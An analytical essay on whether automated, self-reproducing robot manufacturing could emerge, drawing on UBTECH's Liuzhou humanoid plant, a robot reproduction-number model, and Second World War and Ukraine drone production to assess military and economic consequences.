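The world's stock of industrial robots took slightly under seven years to double most recently, compared with Davidson and Hadshar's earlier figure of six years. At the 2025 growth rate, the next doubling would take about eight years. IFR expects annual installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, which would not be a surge.

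China's stock of factory robots grew much faster for a time, doubling in three years from 1 million in 2021 to 2 million in 2024, according to China Daily (2025). Chinese factories added 354,000 robots in 2025. Even if they retired none, the stock grew by only about 17% that year, and at that rate it would take more than four years to double.

Chinese metal and machinery firms installed 78,700 robots in 2025, 44% more than the year before (Popa, 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*). Electronics makers bought the most robots, but metal and machinery firms matter more here because a self-reproducing industry would need many more machines that make machines.

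China's National Bureau of Statistics counted 635,056 industrial robots produced in the first seven months of 2026, up 28.5%, according to *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026). That is almost as many as IFR expects the whole world to install in the full year. The bureau probably counts many machines that IFR does not, so comparing its output figure with IFR's installation figures for earlier years would show a surge that did not happen.

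### UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou

UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, began production at a new plant in Liuzhou, China, on 12 September 2026. The company says the plant can make 10,000 industrial humanoids a year and describes its method as robots building robots. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) reports that a robot can leave the line every ten minutes.

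Sales so far are much lower than these capacities. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). This was about twenty times as many as a year earlier, but less than a fifth of what the new plant could make in six months. Most of the 16,123 humanoids the company sold in that period were smaller models.

UBTECH's two capacity figures are consistent only if the plant is idle most of the time. At ten minutes each, 10,000 robots take 1,667 hours, or about 208 eight-hour shifts. A line running at that pace day and night would make over 52,000 a year. UBTECH may have based the annual figure on demand or the supply of parts, or ten minutes may be the line's best pace rather than its average. But one would also expect a plant that needs human workers to run a single shift a day.

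UBTECH's own Cruzr humanoids unload and stack goods and carry materials around the factory floor. Gasgoo reports that they work with human operators. A production-management system that UBTECH developed with Siemens schedules the work, directs materials and monitors quality. Driverless vehicles and forklifts move finished robots between assembly, testing and storage.

It is harder to tell how much of final assembly is automated. Kanchwala lists the equipment as collaborative robot arms, driverless vehicles, rotating worktables and power-assist manipulators. A power-assist manipulator carries the weight of a heavy part while a worker guides it into position, so people presumably do at least some of the assembly. UBTECH's announcement doesn't give the number of workers or their share of the work.

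The company describes a plant that assembles, tests and stores robots. It mentions no machinery for making motors, gears, batteries or chips, so these probably arrive finished from other factories. The whole site covers 14,000 square metres, about two football pitches, which leaves little room to make parts there as well.

"Robots building robots" therefore overstates what the humanoids do, which is mainly to move things for the people and machines that do the building. Workers with trolleys could replace the humanoids, but production would probably stop if the workers left. The phrase fits FANUC's older factories better in one respect, because robots there machine parts for new robots through the night.

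Testing and storage also make the ten-minute rate look demanding. Each robot undergoes more than four hours of testing, so at full pace the plant would have at least 24 robots in testing at any moment. The automated store holds 112, less than two and a half shifts' output, so UBTECH would have to ship robots almost as fast as it made them. It has not yet shown that it has enough buyers to do so.

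Price is another obstacle. UBTECH's revenue from its 921 full-size robots was 590 million yuan, or about 640,000 yuan (roughly $90,000) each. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000, a third as much. UBTECH's revenue includes profit and perhaps software and services, so the true gap in cost is smaller. Larger production runs should narrow it further.

### Humanoids in car plants

Carmakers are mostly giving humanoids simple handling work. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a robot built by the US company Figure AI takes components out of containers, puts them on a trolley and moves the trolley. Ulrich Wieland, a BMW logistics executive, said that such robots are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. He did not say how much slower.

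A robot that works at half human speed could still be worth having. If it worked 8,000 hours a year, it would do as much as two people who each worked 2,000. But the longer hours only help with jobs that can wait, such as sorting parts overnight. On a moving assembly line, a robot at half speed holds up everyone else.

Mercedes-Benz is testing humanoids made by another US company, Apptronik, to sort and handle components. How reliable such robots need to be depends on what happens after a failure. A packing robot with a 96% success rate drops one part in 25, but it can often pick the part up again. Assembly requires higher reliability because errors accumulate. If a product needs 50 steps, each with a 96% chance of success, and no one corrects mistakes, only 13% of products come out right. To get 96% of them right, each step would have to succeed more than 99.9% of the time.

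Some engineers doubt that factories need humanoids. Ben Armstrong, who directs an industrial research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said they can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines do many repetitive jobs more cheaply. General Motors is trying robots with arms and hands but no legs. These doubts are a good reason not to buy a humanoid for a job that a conveyor belt could do, but a weaker reason to think an industrial explosion is impossible, since that would require machines that can do all the work, with or without legs.

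### An electronics factory that runs on its own products

Siemens' electronics plant in Amberg, Germany, is highly automated but still depends on people. It makes Simatic controllers, the small computers that run production lines, and uses them on its own lines. In the mid-2010s Siemens reported that machines did about three quarters of the work and that the plant finished roughly one product a second, but the plant still employed more than a thousand people.

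Siemens also said that output had grown about eightfold in roughly 25 years with almost no change in the workforce. That is three doublings, so the human labour in each product halved about every eight years. This is far too slow for an industry that is supposed to double its output every year without hiring. Amberg also buys its chips and other components from suppliers, so its controllers help to make controllers in much the same limited sense that UBTECH's humanoids help to make humanoids.

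### A reproduction number for robots

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) gives a precise way to describe "robots building robots". It uses "android" for any general-purpose humanoid robot and treats androids as a population with births and deaths. Its model separates robots made by human-run industry from robots made by other robots.

The number of robots can grow quickly even if robots don't reproduce. Factories installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, but the stock rose by only about 420,000, so roughly 180,000 must have gone out of service. Factories therefore installed more than three robots for each one they lost. This would be rapid reproduction if robots had made the new ones, but people made them, much as people make more cars than they scrap.

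For the part of production that androids do themselves, the model defines a production–feedback number,

*P* = (*r*/*δ*) e^(*Ka*).

Here *r* is the number of new androids that one working android contributes each year, counting its work in all the industries involved, *δ* is the fraction of androids that retire each year, and *a* is the number in use, in billions. *K* describes how growth in the android population affects each android's productivity. It is positive if productivity rises and negative if it falls, perhaps because materials or energy run short.

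Without feedback, *P* is the number of androids that one android adds over its working life. It is similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the average number of people each patient infects. An android population can grow unaided if *P* is above 1, but shrinks if *P* is below 1 unless people keep adding to it.

Suppose androids last eight years on average, so *δ* is 0.125. If each contributes a tenth of a new android a year, *P* is 0.8 and the population cannot sustain itself. If each contributes a fifth, *P* is 1.6 and the population grows, but takes about nine years to double. To double in one year, each android would have to contribute about 0.82 new ones, making *P* about 6.5. Crossing the threshold of *P* = 1 would therefore be historic, but the growth that followed could be slow.

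The model has four regimes:

| Regime | Who makes the androids | What happens to their number |
|---|---|---|
| Externally manufactured | Human-run industry makes nearly all of them | It depends on human investment |
| Android-assisted | Androids make a noticeable difference, but human-run industry still contributes more | It still depends mainly on human investment |
| Self-sustaining but saturated | Androids can replace themselves, with negative feedback | It levels off |
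| Self-amplifying | Androids more than replace themselves, with neutral or positive feedback | It keeps growing until something outside the model stops it |

Positive feedback can also create a tipping point. If *r*/*δ* is 0.95 and *K* is 0.1, a small android population dies out on its own, but one larger than about 510 million grows.

Zaccone and colleagues fit the human-run part of the model to a scenario that rises from 10,000 androids in 2025 to a billion in 2050. Extended to 2100, the scenario reaches about 4 billion androids against 10.2 billion people. These numbers are weak evidence about the future because both endpoints are rough estimates or market forecasts, and the path between them follows the shape of a projection for the United States. Reaching the scenario's 626,000 androids by 2030 would require about twelve plants the size of Liuzhou running at full capacity for five years.

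The threshold value of *r*/*δ* that androids would need to match the human population by 2100 is more useful than the forecast. When Zaccone and colleagues varied the uncertain inputs across 4,096 combinations, this threshold had a median of about 2, with 95% of values between 1.2 and 3.4. The required *r* depended most on how long androids last, which nobody has been able to measure for machines this new.

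### Which regime today's factories are in

Humanoid production is in the first regime. To see how far it is from the threshold, suppose Liuzhou reached its full capacity of 10,000 robots a year and humanoids did 2% of all the labour involved, including the labour in bought-in parts. Humanoids would then account for 200 new robots a year. With a world stock of 10,000 humanoids that last eight years, *P* would be about 0.16. Even this is probably too high, since the plant has only just opened and the stock has grown since 2025.

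The model leaves out industrial robot arms, which are further along than humanoids and probably belong in the second regime. They weld, machine and paint parts for many kinds of equipment, including other robots. A self-reproducing industry would rely heavily on them, so counting only humanoids could make industry look less automated than it is.

It will be hard to tell early on whether an android population is heading for the third regime or the fourth. They differ in the sign of *K*, but feedback has almost no effect while androids are scarce. Even with 100 million of them, a *K* of 0.1 or −0.1 changes *P* by only 1%. Better AI could change *r* quickly at any population size, because a software update can give every compatible robot a new skill at once. The model does not account for such a jump because it holds *r* constant.

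### Signs that industry is nearing self-reproduction

Robot sales and announced capacity are poor indicators of automation, since both can rise steeply while people do the same share of the work. Zaccone and colleagues recommend measuring how many robots retire, how many productive hours they work and what share of robot manufacturing they do. They also accept that full autonomy would require several linked production chains to work without people, which a single number such as *P* cannot show.

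The most direct measure of how automated robot production is would be the share of a robot's parts that factories make without people, traced back through suppliers to the mine. Removing the last worker from an assembly plant would hardly change this share if the gears and chips still came from staffed factories. Counting every part equally would overstate automation, because a robot contains many screws that machines already make. Weighting each part by the human hours that go into it would be more accurate.

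An industry that doubled its output every year with a fixed workforce would have to halve the human hours per robot every year, compared with about every eight years at Amberg. If a robot takes 2,000 hours of labour across its whole supply chain and machines do 90% of it, people still spend 200 hours on each robot. At that rate, making a million robots a year would take 100,000 full-time workers, and making a billion would take 100 million.

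The number of robot-hours needed to build a robot shows whether robots could supply the labour themselves. If building one took 2,000 robot-hours and each robot worked 6,000 hours a year for five years, a robot would provide enough labour over its life to build 15 more robots. Some of that labour would have to go into building factories, power plants and machine tools, but there would be plenty left over. *P* is near zero today mainly because robots can do only a limited range of jobs, so a rapid increase in that range would matter more than another record year for sales.

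Factories now usually take one to two years to build, which limits how quickly robot manufacturing could spread. Making a robot in ten minutes does not shorten the time needed to build the next production line. Clearer evidence that this limit is easing would be a series of similar plants, each going from bare ground to full output in less time and with fewer construction workers than the last, with machines from the earlier plants doing much of the building.

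## What mass production of weapons has achieved in war

A country whose industry doubled every year could soon build many more weapons than its rivals. The advantage would depend on how much numbers matter in battle, how many of the weapons reach the fighting and how long the war lasts. The main evidence comes from the Second World War and the war in Ukraine. Weapons production in both wars relied on human workers, so they are better evidence of the effects of mass than of automation.

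### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised two simple models of how numbers affect a battle. Suppose *R* red units fight *G* green ones. Each red unit destroys *r* green units an hour, and each green unit destroys *g* red ones. If every unit can aim at a target, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

d*R*/d*t* = −*gG* and d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*

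*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) shows, by dividing one equation by the other and integrating, that *rR*² − *gG*² stays constant throughout the battle. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, hence the name "square law". If 2,000 units fight 1,000 of equal quality until the smaller side is destroyed, √(2,000² − 1,000²), or about 1,732, survive. The larger side loses only about 268 units because it has more guns firing at fewer targets, and this advantage grows as the battle goes on.

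The linear law applies when a side cannot use its extra numbers, as in hand-to-hand fighting on a narrow front. It also applies when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a larger force then offers more targets. If the units are of equal quality, both sides lose the same number, so a force of 2,000 that destroys a force of 1,000 has 1,000 left.

An industrial lead counts for more under the square law than under the linear law. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival. To offset that advantage, the rival's weapons would have to be 16 times as effective under the square law but only four times as effective under the linear law.

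Even under the square law, a larger force gets the full benefit of its numbers only if it fights all at once. In MacKay's example, a red force has twice as many units as green, and each green unit is three times as effective. Red wins if everyone fights together, but if green can fight half of the reds first and then the other half, green wins with nearly 60% of its force left. Production totals therefore greatly overstate the military value of weapons that arrive in small batches or sit in depots far from the front.

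Real battles fit both laws poorly. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, used daily records from two large Second World War battles and found that neither law fitted well or consistently better than the other. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) also rejects both laws for the Ardennes. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on land battles, none of which established the square law. All nine used data that the institute had compiled, so they are not fully independent of one another.

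The best-known success of Lanchester's square law is its fit to the 1945 battle for the Pacific island of Iwo Jima. According to *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), the square law explains 99% of the variation in the daily figures. But the linear law explains 90%, and a good fit is easier to get because the daily record covers only American troops.

MacKay suggests that the results are poor because the square law assumes constant slaughter without tactics, and few people keep accurate records in such conditions. Battles with good records tend to be strings of smaller fights.

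Some researchers have used battle data to estimate how strongly numbers count. One analysis of a range of battles, cited by MacKay, implies that strength grows with numbers to the power of about 0.7. A fourfold advantage in numbers would then offset only a 2.6-fold advantage in weapon effectiveness. The best-fitting values vary so much between battles that nobody could use them to predict the next one. Lanchester had air combat in mind, and large groups of autonomous weapons might fit his assumptions better than infantry do, but there are no data on such a battle. His laws are useful for estimating what an advantage in numbers could be worth, which ranges from very little to a great deal.

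### Output in the Second World War

The Allies made far more of almost every kind of weapon than the Axis did. The figures below are from *Why the Rich Won* (Harrison, 2004). A combatant-year is one person serving in a country's armed forces for one year of the war.

| | Allies | Axis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatant-years | 106.4 million | 76.9 million | 1.4 |
| Combat aircraft | 370,000 | 144,000 | 2.6 |
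| Guns | 1.36 million | 462,000 | 2.9 |
| Armoured vehicles | 216,000 | 51,000 | 4.3 |
| Major naval vessels | 8,999 | 1,734 | 5.2 |

Mark Harrison, an economic historian, argues that economic size decided the Second World War once it became a long war. The Allied great powers had 2.4 times the GDP of the Axis great powers before the war, twice as much at the low point in 1941 and 3.3 times as much in 1944. In his view, a country's prewar size and wealth determined what it could send to the front far more than its plans and preparations did.

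Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, limits this argument to the years from 1942. Before then, Germany and Japan conquered huge territories from richer opponents through surprise, speed and skill. Their armies remained better than Allied armies of equal size, and the British and Americans built up a three-to-one advantage before taking on the main Axis forces in the west and the Pacific.

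Harrison disputes the objection that morale and leadership win wars, arguing that armies rarely lost the will to fight in either world war and that defeat usually made them more determined. The German and Japanese armies held together through years of heavy losses. Harrison answers the objection that generals have to use their resources well by arguing that a side with plenty of resources can recover from bad decisions. The Allies recovered from their failed landing at Gallipoli in 1915, whereas the Axis did not recover from its defeat at Stalingrad.

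These are good answers for long wars between large industrial coalitions, but Harrison's evidence comes from only two such wars. Harrison accepts that economics would have mattered little if the aggressors' plans for quick victories had worked, as they did against France in 1940. Britain was not short of weapons. It was already building more aircraft than any other country, according to Edgerton in *The Economics of the Second World War*, and the Allies lost because the French army was defeated in the field. A country with a growing industrial lead would need time to turn it into weapons, and its rivals would have a reason to strike before it could.

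### Weapons that never reached the battlefield

Production totals also include weapons lost before anyone could use them. Phillips Payson O'Brien, in another chapter of *The Economics of the Second World War*, argues that the Allies won mainly by destroying Axis equipment before it reached a battle. Bombers and submarines stopped raw materials from reaching factories. Bombing held German aircraft output in the second half of 1943 about 10% below plan. Aircraft also crashed on the way to the front because of poor pilot training or bad construction. At times Japan lost up to twice as many aircraft outside combat as in it.

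Land battles destroyed comparatively little equipment. O'Brien puts German tank losses at Kursk, often described as the greatest tank battle in history, at about 0.2% of a year's output. Tanks and other armoured vehicles made up less than 8% of German arms production in July 1944, while aircraft made up almost half.

This complicates Harrison's argument but does not refute it, because the Allies needed a great deal of industry to build the ships and aircraft that did this damage. It also suggests that a fast-growing automated industry would be a target. Its mines, power stations and factories would depend on one another, so a rival with far fewer weapons might slow the whole system by repeatedly hitting a few critical parts.

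### Conversion and growth

The United States took several years to prepare its industry for war. The government set up its first agency to study mobilisation in August 1939 and was still reorganising the effort in May 1943, according to the history *Industrial Mobilization*. Production peaked in late 1943.

US tank production grew rapidly early in the Second World War. Factories made about 300 tanks in 1940, 4,100 in 1941, 25,000 in 1942 and 29,500 in 1943, according to rounded figures from the History Learning Site. Annual output doubled in less than four months on average between 1940 and 1942, but grew by only 18% in 1943.

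The early growth was so fast because the country was converting an existing economy. Harrison calculates that the United States moved 31% or 32% of its national income to the war effort between 1941 and 1943. American GDP took six years, from 1938 to 1944, to nearly double, even though millions of unemployed people were available to work. A country that raises military spending from 3% to 45% of its output can make fifteen times as many weapons without any economic growth, but it can do this only once.

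An industrial explosion would remove this ceiling because the economy itself would keep doubling. It would also make conversion more dangerous, because a country could spend years building robots and machine tools for civilian use and then switch them to making weapons within months. A rival that counted only the country's weapons would notice the threat late.

Automation would also weaken one of the main reasons rich countries have won long wars. Harrison argues that poor countries could not mobilise fully because most of their people worked on farms with low productivity. If too many of them left for the army or the arms factories, the cities went hungry. The Soviet Union was a rare exception, moving 44% of its output to the war in two years despite its poverty. If machines did the farming and the manufacturing, a government could expand its arsenal without having to choose between arms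 and food.

### Drone output in Ukraine and Russia

The war in Ukraine is the best current example of very large-scale weapons production, but most of the figures come from governments with an interest in exaggerating their own output or the enemy's plans. Ukraine built around 4 million drones and other robotic systems in 2025, according to *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* (Urbanski, 2026), a guest commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the country was making 10 million drones a year and aimed to reach 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Plans to Double Drone Production to 20M Per Year*). If both figures are right, output rose 2.5-fold in about a year.

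*Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reported in October that drone deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025. That is a rise of about 270%, not the 370% in the headline, and it covers one agency's deliveries rather than the country's total production. The agency's contracts grew even faster, to 5.5 times the previous year's, which may mean that manufacturers were struggling to keep up with orders.

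Long-range drones are a small part of Ukraine's drone production. In August 2026, Zelensky said that Ukraine was "averaging 300" a day and that the goal was 1,000. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) treats the 300 as daily production, although Zelensky may have meant launches. An analyst who compared Russian and Ukrainian official statements in April counted 237 launches a day. Making 300 a day would add up to about 110,000 a year, about 1% of the 10 million drones that Ukraine says it makes.

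Russia fired more than 50,000 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukraine in 2025, according to the RUSI commentary. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that leaked documents from Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, describe a carbon-fibre plant that could raise output of such drones by 78% by 2029. The plant would supply material for 28,000 more drone bodies a year, which implies current output of about 36,000 a year. That is well below the number fired in 2025, so the two counts probably cover different types. Zelensky has said, citing Ukrainian intelligence, that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*).

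Ukraine's reported growth in weapons production is very fast, but it resembles American tank production in 1942 more than an industrial explosion. Ukraine started from a low base, moved people and money into one kind of product, and drew on foreign aid and imported parts. It did not have to double its supply of steel, electricity or machine tools.

### What limited the drones

Both sides depend on China for parts. The RUSI commentary estimates that China makes between 90% and 98% of the permanent magnets used in drone motors. Since 2025, China has been tightening export controls on the rare earths they contain. Ukraine can therefore assemble millions of drones but cannot reproduce the industry behind them, so its drone industry is far from closure in the sense used in NASA's lunar study.

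The number of operators also limits how many drones an army can use. Ten million drones a year is about 27,000 a day. If a crew of three could fly five a day, using them all would take roughly 16,000 people on duty at any time. An army can find that many, although they need training and are exposed to attack. With a hundred times as many drones, it would need 1.6 million people. A large increase in production would therefore be of little use unless the drones could operate with much less human control.

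Jamming also gives armies a reason to make weapons autonomous, even when they have enough pilots. A pilot usually controls a small drone by radio, and the enemy can block the signal. Crews get around this by flying some drones on long fibre-optic cables, but the cables limit range and can snag. A drone that finds its own target needs neither a radio link nor a cable.

Interceptors have also limited what large numbers of drones can achieve. Zelensky says that Ukraine shoots down over 90% of ordinary Shaheds but only about 55% of the newer jet-powered ones, according to Fratsyvir. Russia launched more than 2,730 jet-powered drones in September 2026, so at that rate about 1,200 would have got through. Russia would have had to launch more than 12,000 ordinary Shaheds to get the same number through. Until Ukraine finds a better defence, the improved design therefore helps Russia at least as much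 as a fourfold increase in numbers would.

Defence has become cheaper too. A Ukrainian foundation told reporters that its interceptor drones cost less than $2,000 each. The RUSI commentary reports, however, that defenders in the recent Iran war fired interceptors costing millions at drones costing a few thousand dollars, and that the United States used about half its stock of Patriot missiles. Cheap mass production gives an attacker a large advantage while the defender relies on expensive weapons, but the defender can mass-produce cheap weapons too.

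### How far mass moved the front

The front in Ukraine moved slowly while drone production rose sharply. By most counts, Russia took less than 2% of Ukraine's territory in 2024 and 2025 combined. Both sides were expanding production, so their gains partly offset each other, and drones made it dangerous for troops and vehicles to gather for an attack. Mass production seems to have helped defenders at least as much as attackers. The slow-moving front does not mean that drones achieved little, because Ukraine might have lost far more ground without them.

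Drones had a clearer effect far behind the lines. Ukrainian attacks on refineries helped reduce Russian petrol production to about 80,000 tonnes a day by late August 2026, against domestic demand of 115,000, according to Reuters figures that Militarnyi cites. Russia began importing petrol and rationing sales in some regions. The long-range drones used in these attacks were a tiny fraction of Ukraine's output, which fits O'Brien's argument that a weapon's ability to reach an enemy's supplies matters more than the number made.

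Little of this production appears to have needed advanced automation. Ukraine relies on many small firms, whose workers assemble drones from motors, cameras and circuit boards made in other factories. If final assembly took five hours per drone, 10 million a year would need only 25,000 full-time workers. Replacing them with robots would free some people for the army but would not increase output much if magnets or chips were scarce. The parts come from more automated factories, mostly outside Ukraine, and nobody has published a figure for the labour in the whole supply chain.

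### Whether China's robot industry would decide a war

Urbanski mainly argues in the RUSI commentary that if machines do most of the fighting, the winner will be the power that can combine AI with robotics and build the resulting machines by the million, and that China is now that power. He previously worked on AI partnerships at Google and on military hardware at Airbus. The views are his own, not the institute's.

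The case rests mainly on manufacturing. China installs about nine times as many industrial robots a year as the United States. Chinese firms sold almost 90% of the world's humanoid robots in 2025, and the parts for a Western robot cost nearly three times as much as those for a Chinese one. China also added more than eight times as much electricity-generating capacity as the United States in 2024. Urbanski argues that aircraft, boats and four-legged robots would use many of the same motors, batteries and sensors as humanoids, which he does not expect to do the fighting.

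The Second World War supports part of this argument. Harrison's evidence suggests that China's industrial base would be a great advantage in a long war, especially if its opponents failed to pool their resources as the Allies did. O'Brien's evidence is a reason for caution, because factories have to keep running under attack and their products have to reach the front. Most small drones have a short range, so a country fighting across a sea would also need ships or aircraft to carry them. An enemy could then destroy many drones at once by sinking a ship or shooting down an aircraft.

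Ukraine's experience fits the claim about parts better than the claim about robots. Ukraine built millions of drones with few industrial robots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of them, but by mid-2026 its suppliers had delivered fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems the Pentagon had ordered under its drone initiative. Urgency, simple designs and a willingness to buy from new firms seem to have mattered much more than the number of robots. Ukraine also shortened its design cycles to weeks, which is hard to do on a production line built for one model.

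Commentators often quote an estimate that China's civilian drone factories could make nearly a billion armed drones a year if ordered to, which would be a hundred times Ukraine's claimed output in 2026. This is much too high to use as a forecast, because civilian factories do not make explosives or train operators, and their suppliers would also have to expand. The estimate may describe what final assembly lines could do with unlimited parts.

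Urbanski's argument about AI is weaker. He says that the American lead has "evaporated", but the best Chinese models are still some months behind. He also accepts that the United States is ahead in software for autonomous machines, that AI robots failed nine out of ten everyday tasks in one set of tests, and that China has not fought a war since 1979. The historical cases make it plausible that China would outproduce any rival in a long war of machines, but they do not show that it would win a short one.

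### Whether autonomous weapons could kill on a catastrophic scale

Some researchers worry that cheap autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) conclude that, in the near future, autonomous weapons alone are unlikely to kill at least a million people across several regions of the world within a few years.

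They give several reasons. Armies would need far more of the weapons than anyone was buying, and would then have to deliver them to places where people live. Very small drones would be easier to mass-produce, but their short range and low power would limit what they could do. States that want to kill on this scale already have nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, most of which would probably cost less per death. Terrorists would find it hard to prepare such a large attack unnoticed.

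The argument about supply has weakened since then. Maas and colleagues cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 80,000 military surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over ten years, and another that consumer drone sales would reach 9.6 million a year by 2030. Ukraine now says that it alone makes more than that. Maas and colleagues had noted that states might greatly increase production if they expected to fight an equal opponent.

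Even so, the number of drones is a poor guide to the number of deaths. Russia has suffered roughly 1.4 million dead and wounded from all weapons since 2022, according to the RUSI commentary, while Ukraine built about 4 million drones in 2025 alone. Many of those drones were for reconnaissance, and many others missed, broke down or were stopped by defences. But soldiers have shelter and jammers that most civilians lack, so a deliberate attack on an unprepared population could kill far more people per weapon.

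In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin identifies four conditions for drones to cause a global catastrophe: artificial general intelligence arrives late compared with simpler AI and manufacturing, drones cost less than a dollar each, defences lag behind, and major powers adopt swarms as strategic weapons against civilians. He puts the chance of extinction from drones alone at around 1%, but thinks they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war that also involved nuclear or biological weapons.

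Turchin also wrote that advances in manufacturing could allow tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s. Ukraine's claimed output for 2026 is about 10 million, and even its cheap interceptors cost far more than the dollar each that his forecast depended on.

An industrial explosion could bring it closer. Maas and colleagues limit their conclusion to roughly the next decade and make an exception for radical breakthroughs in manufacturing, and a self-reproducing industry would be one. Annual drone production would have to double ten times to go from 10 million to 10 billion. That would take about a decade at one doubling a year, and less if a government converted existing factories. Turchin's first condition is a reason to doubt this. If an industrial explosion requires artificial general intelligence, the cheapest drones would arrive only after a technology he regards as the greater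 danger.

The same factories could build defences, but only for people whose governments wanted to protect them. Maas and colleagues single out genocide and mass repression for more study, and a shortage of weapons has seldom been the obstacle to either. In Rwanda in 1994, organised groups killed more than half a million people in about a hundred days, largely with machetes and small arms, but they needed many thousands of willing participants. A government with autonomous weapons would need far fewer participants, and it could kill on that scale with far fewer weapons than Turchin's billions.

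## Models of whether one country's lead would last

If one country automated its industry first, the danger to others would depend on whether its lead grew, held steady or faded. Researchers have tried to predict this with growth models, and their results depend mainly on whether growth accelerates and how quickly rivals can copy the leader.

### How a head start changes over time

Suppose two countries follow the same path, but one starts two years earlier. If output doubles every year, the leader always has four times the follower's output. If each country instead adds one unit of output a year, the leader's percentage lead shrinks. A leader with 12 units against 10 is 20% ahead, but only 2% ahead when the figures reach 102 and 100.

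If growth accelerates, a two-year head start becomes a larger and larger advantage. For example, if the leader's output after *t* years is 1/(10 − *t*), the follower's is 1/(12 − *t*), which is the same curve two years late.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.083 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 0.48 | 21 |

The formula gives infinite output in year 10, so some limit must stop growth before then. If the leader stopped growing at an output of 10, the follower would reach that level two years later. Such an economic lead could therefore be enormous but brief, and its importance would depend on what the leader did with it.

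Binder's input-output calculations give steady exponential growth, so they imply a constant ratio rather than a widening one.

### The argument that one country could outgrow the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that accelerating growth could let one country produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. He calls the piece speculative and does not consider whether other countries would use force to prevent this.

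His main argument uses the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. Under this equation a country's growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The outputs in the table follow it with *k* equal to 1, which means that starting 20% larger has the same effect as starting two years earlier. The US economy is about eight times the size of Britain's. With ordinary growth at equal rates it would stay eight times as large, but with this kind of growth Britain's share would shrink towards nothing.

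Davidson expects growth to accelerate after AGI because a country could then spend its output on making more labour. As in Binder's calculation, this alone gives only steady growth. For growth to accelerate, the extra labour would also have to improve the technology.

The first difficulty is that countries that trade freely share many of the benefits of each other's size, so the equation applies better to trading blocs than to single countries. The United States has about 25% of world output. If it tried to grow without trading partners, the countries that produce the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

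Davidson thinks the United States could reach that level through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The US share is 25%, so it cannot itself rise eightfold, but it would reach 73% if US output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

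No country makes everything it needs, however. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, and argues that a leader might accept this because fast growth would soon make up the loss. If output doubled every week, recovery would take less than two weeks. If it doubled every year, recovery would take about 19 months, and a government might struggle to justify shortages for that long. The leader might also lose more than its rivals if they controlled a vital input such as lithography machines. Davidson considers a gradual separation more plausible, in which the leader's growth would slow but its output would never fall.

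A bloc that abandoned the rest of the world would also set a precedent for its own members to split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may prefer not to form the bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a national government can stop part of its own country from breaking away.

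### Copying and foreign factories

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to the idea that a lead would last, because followers can copy the leader's discoveries instead of making their own. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the 20th century partly because they could adopt existing technology. Firms and countries can also learn a lot from a product without stealing anything. A country that buys a robot, for example, can take it apart to see how it works. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model in 2024, which included a graph showing that the model did better when it had more computing time to answer, made similar systems much easier for others to build.

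To stop this, a government would have to block sales that would make its own companies and citizens richer. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do so under normal conditions. He suggests it might happen if a small group seized power and deliberately pursued dominance, or if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

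No single country has most of the world's factories, raw materials or workers. If an American company develops AGI, it can earn the most by selling the system's services wherever there are machines and people to direct. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to make robots with existing German machines. Those robots and the ones they build are then in Germany. If several AI companies compete for German customers, the German factory owners may keep most of the profit. An AI company with no competitors could charge much more, and might eventually buy the factories.

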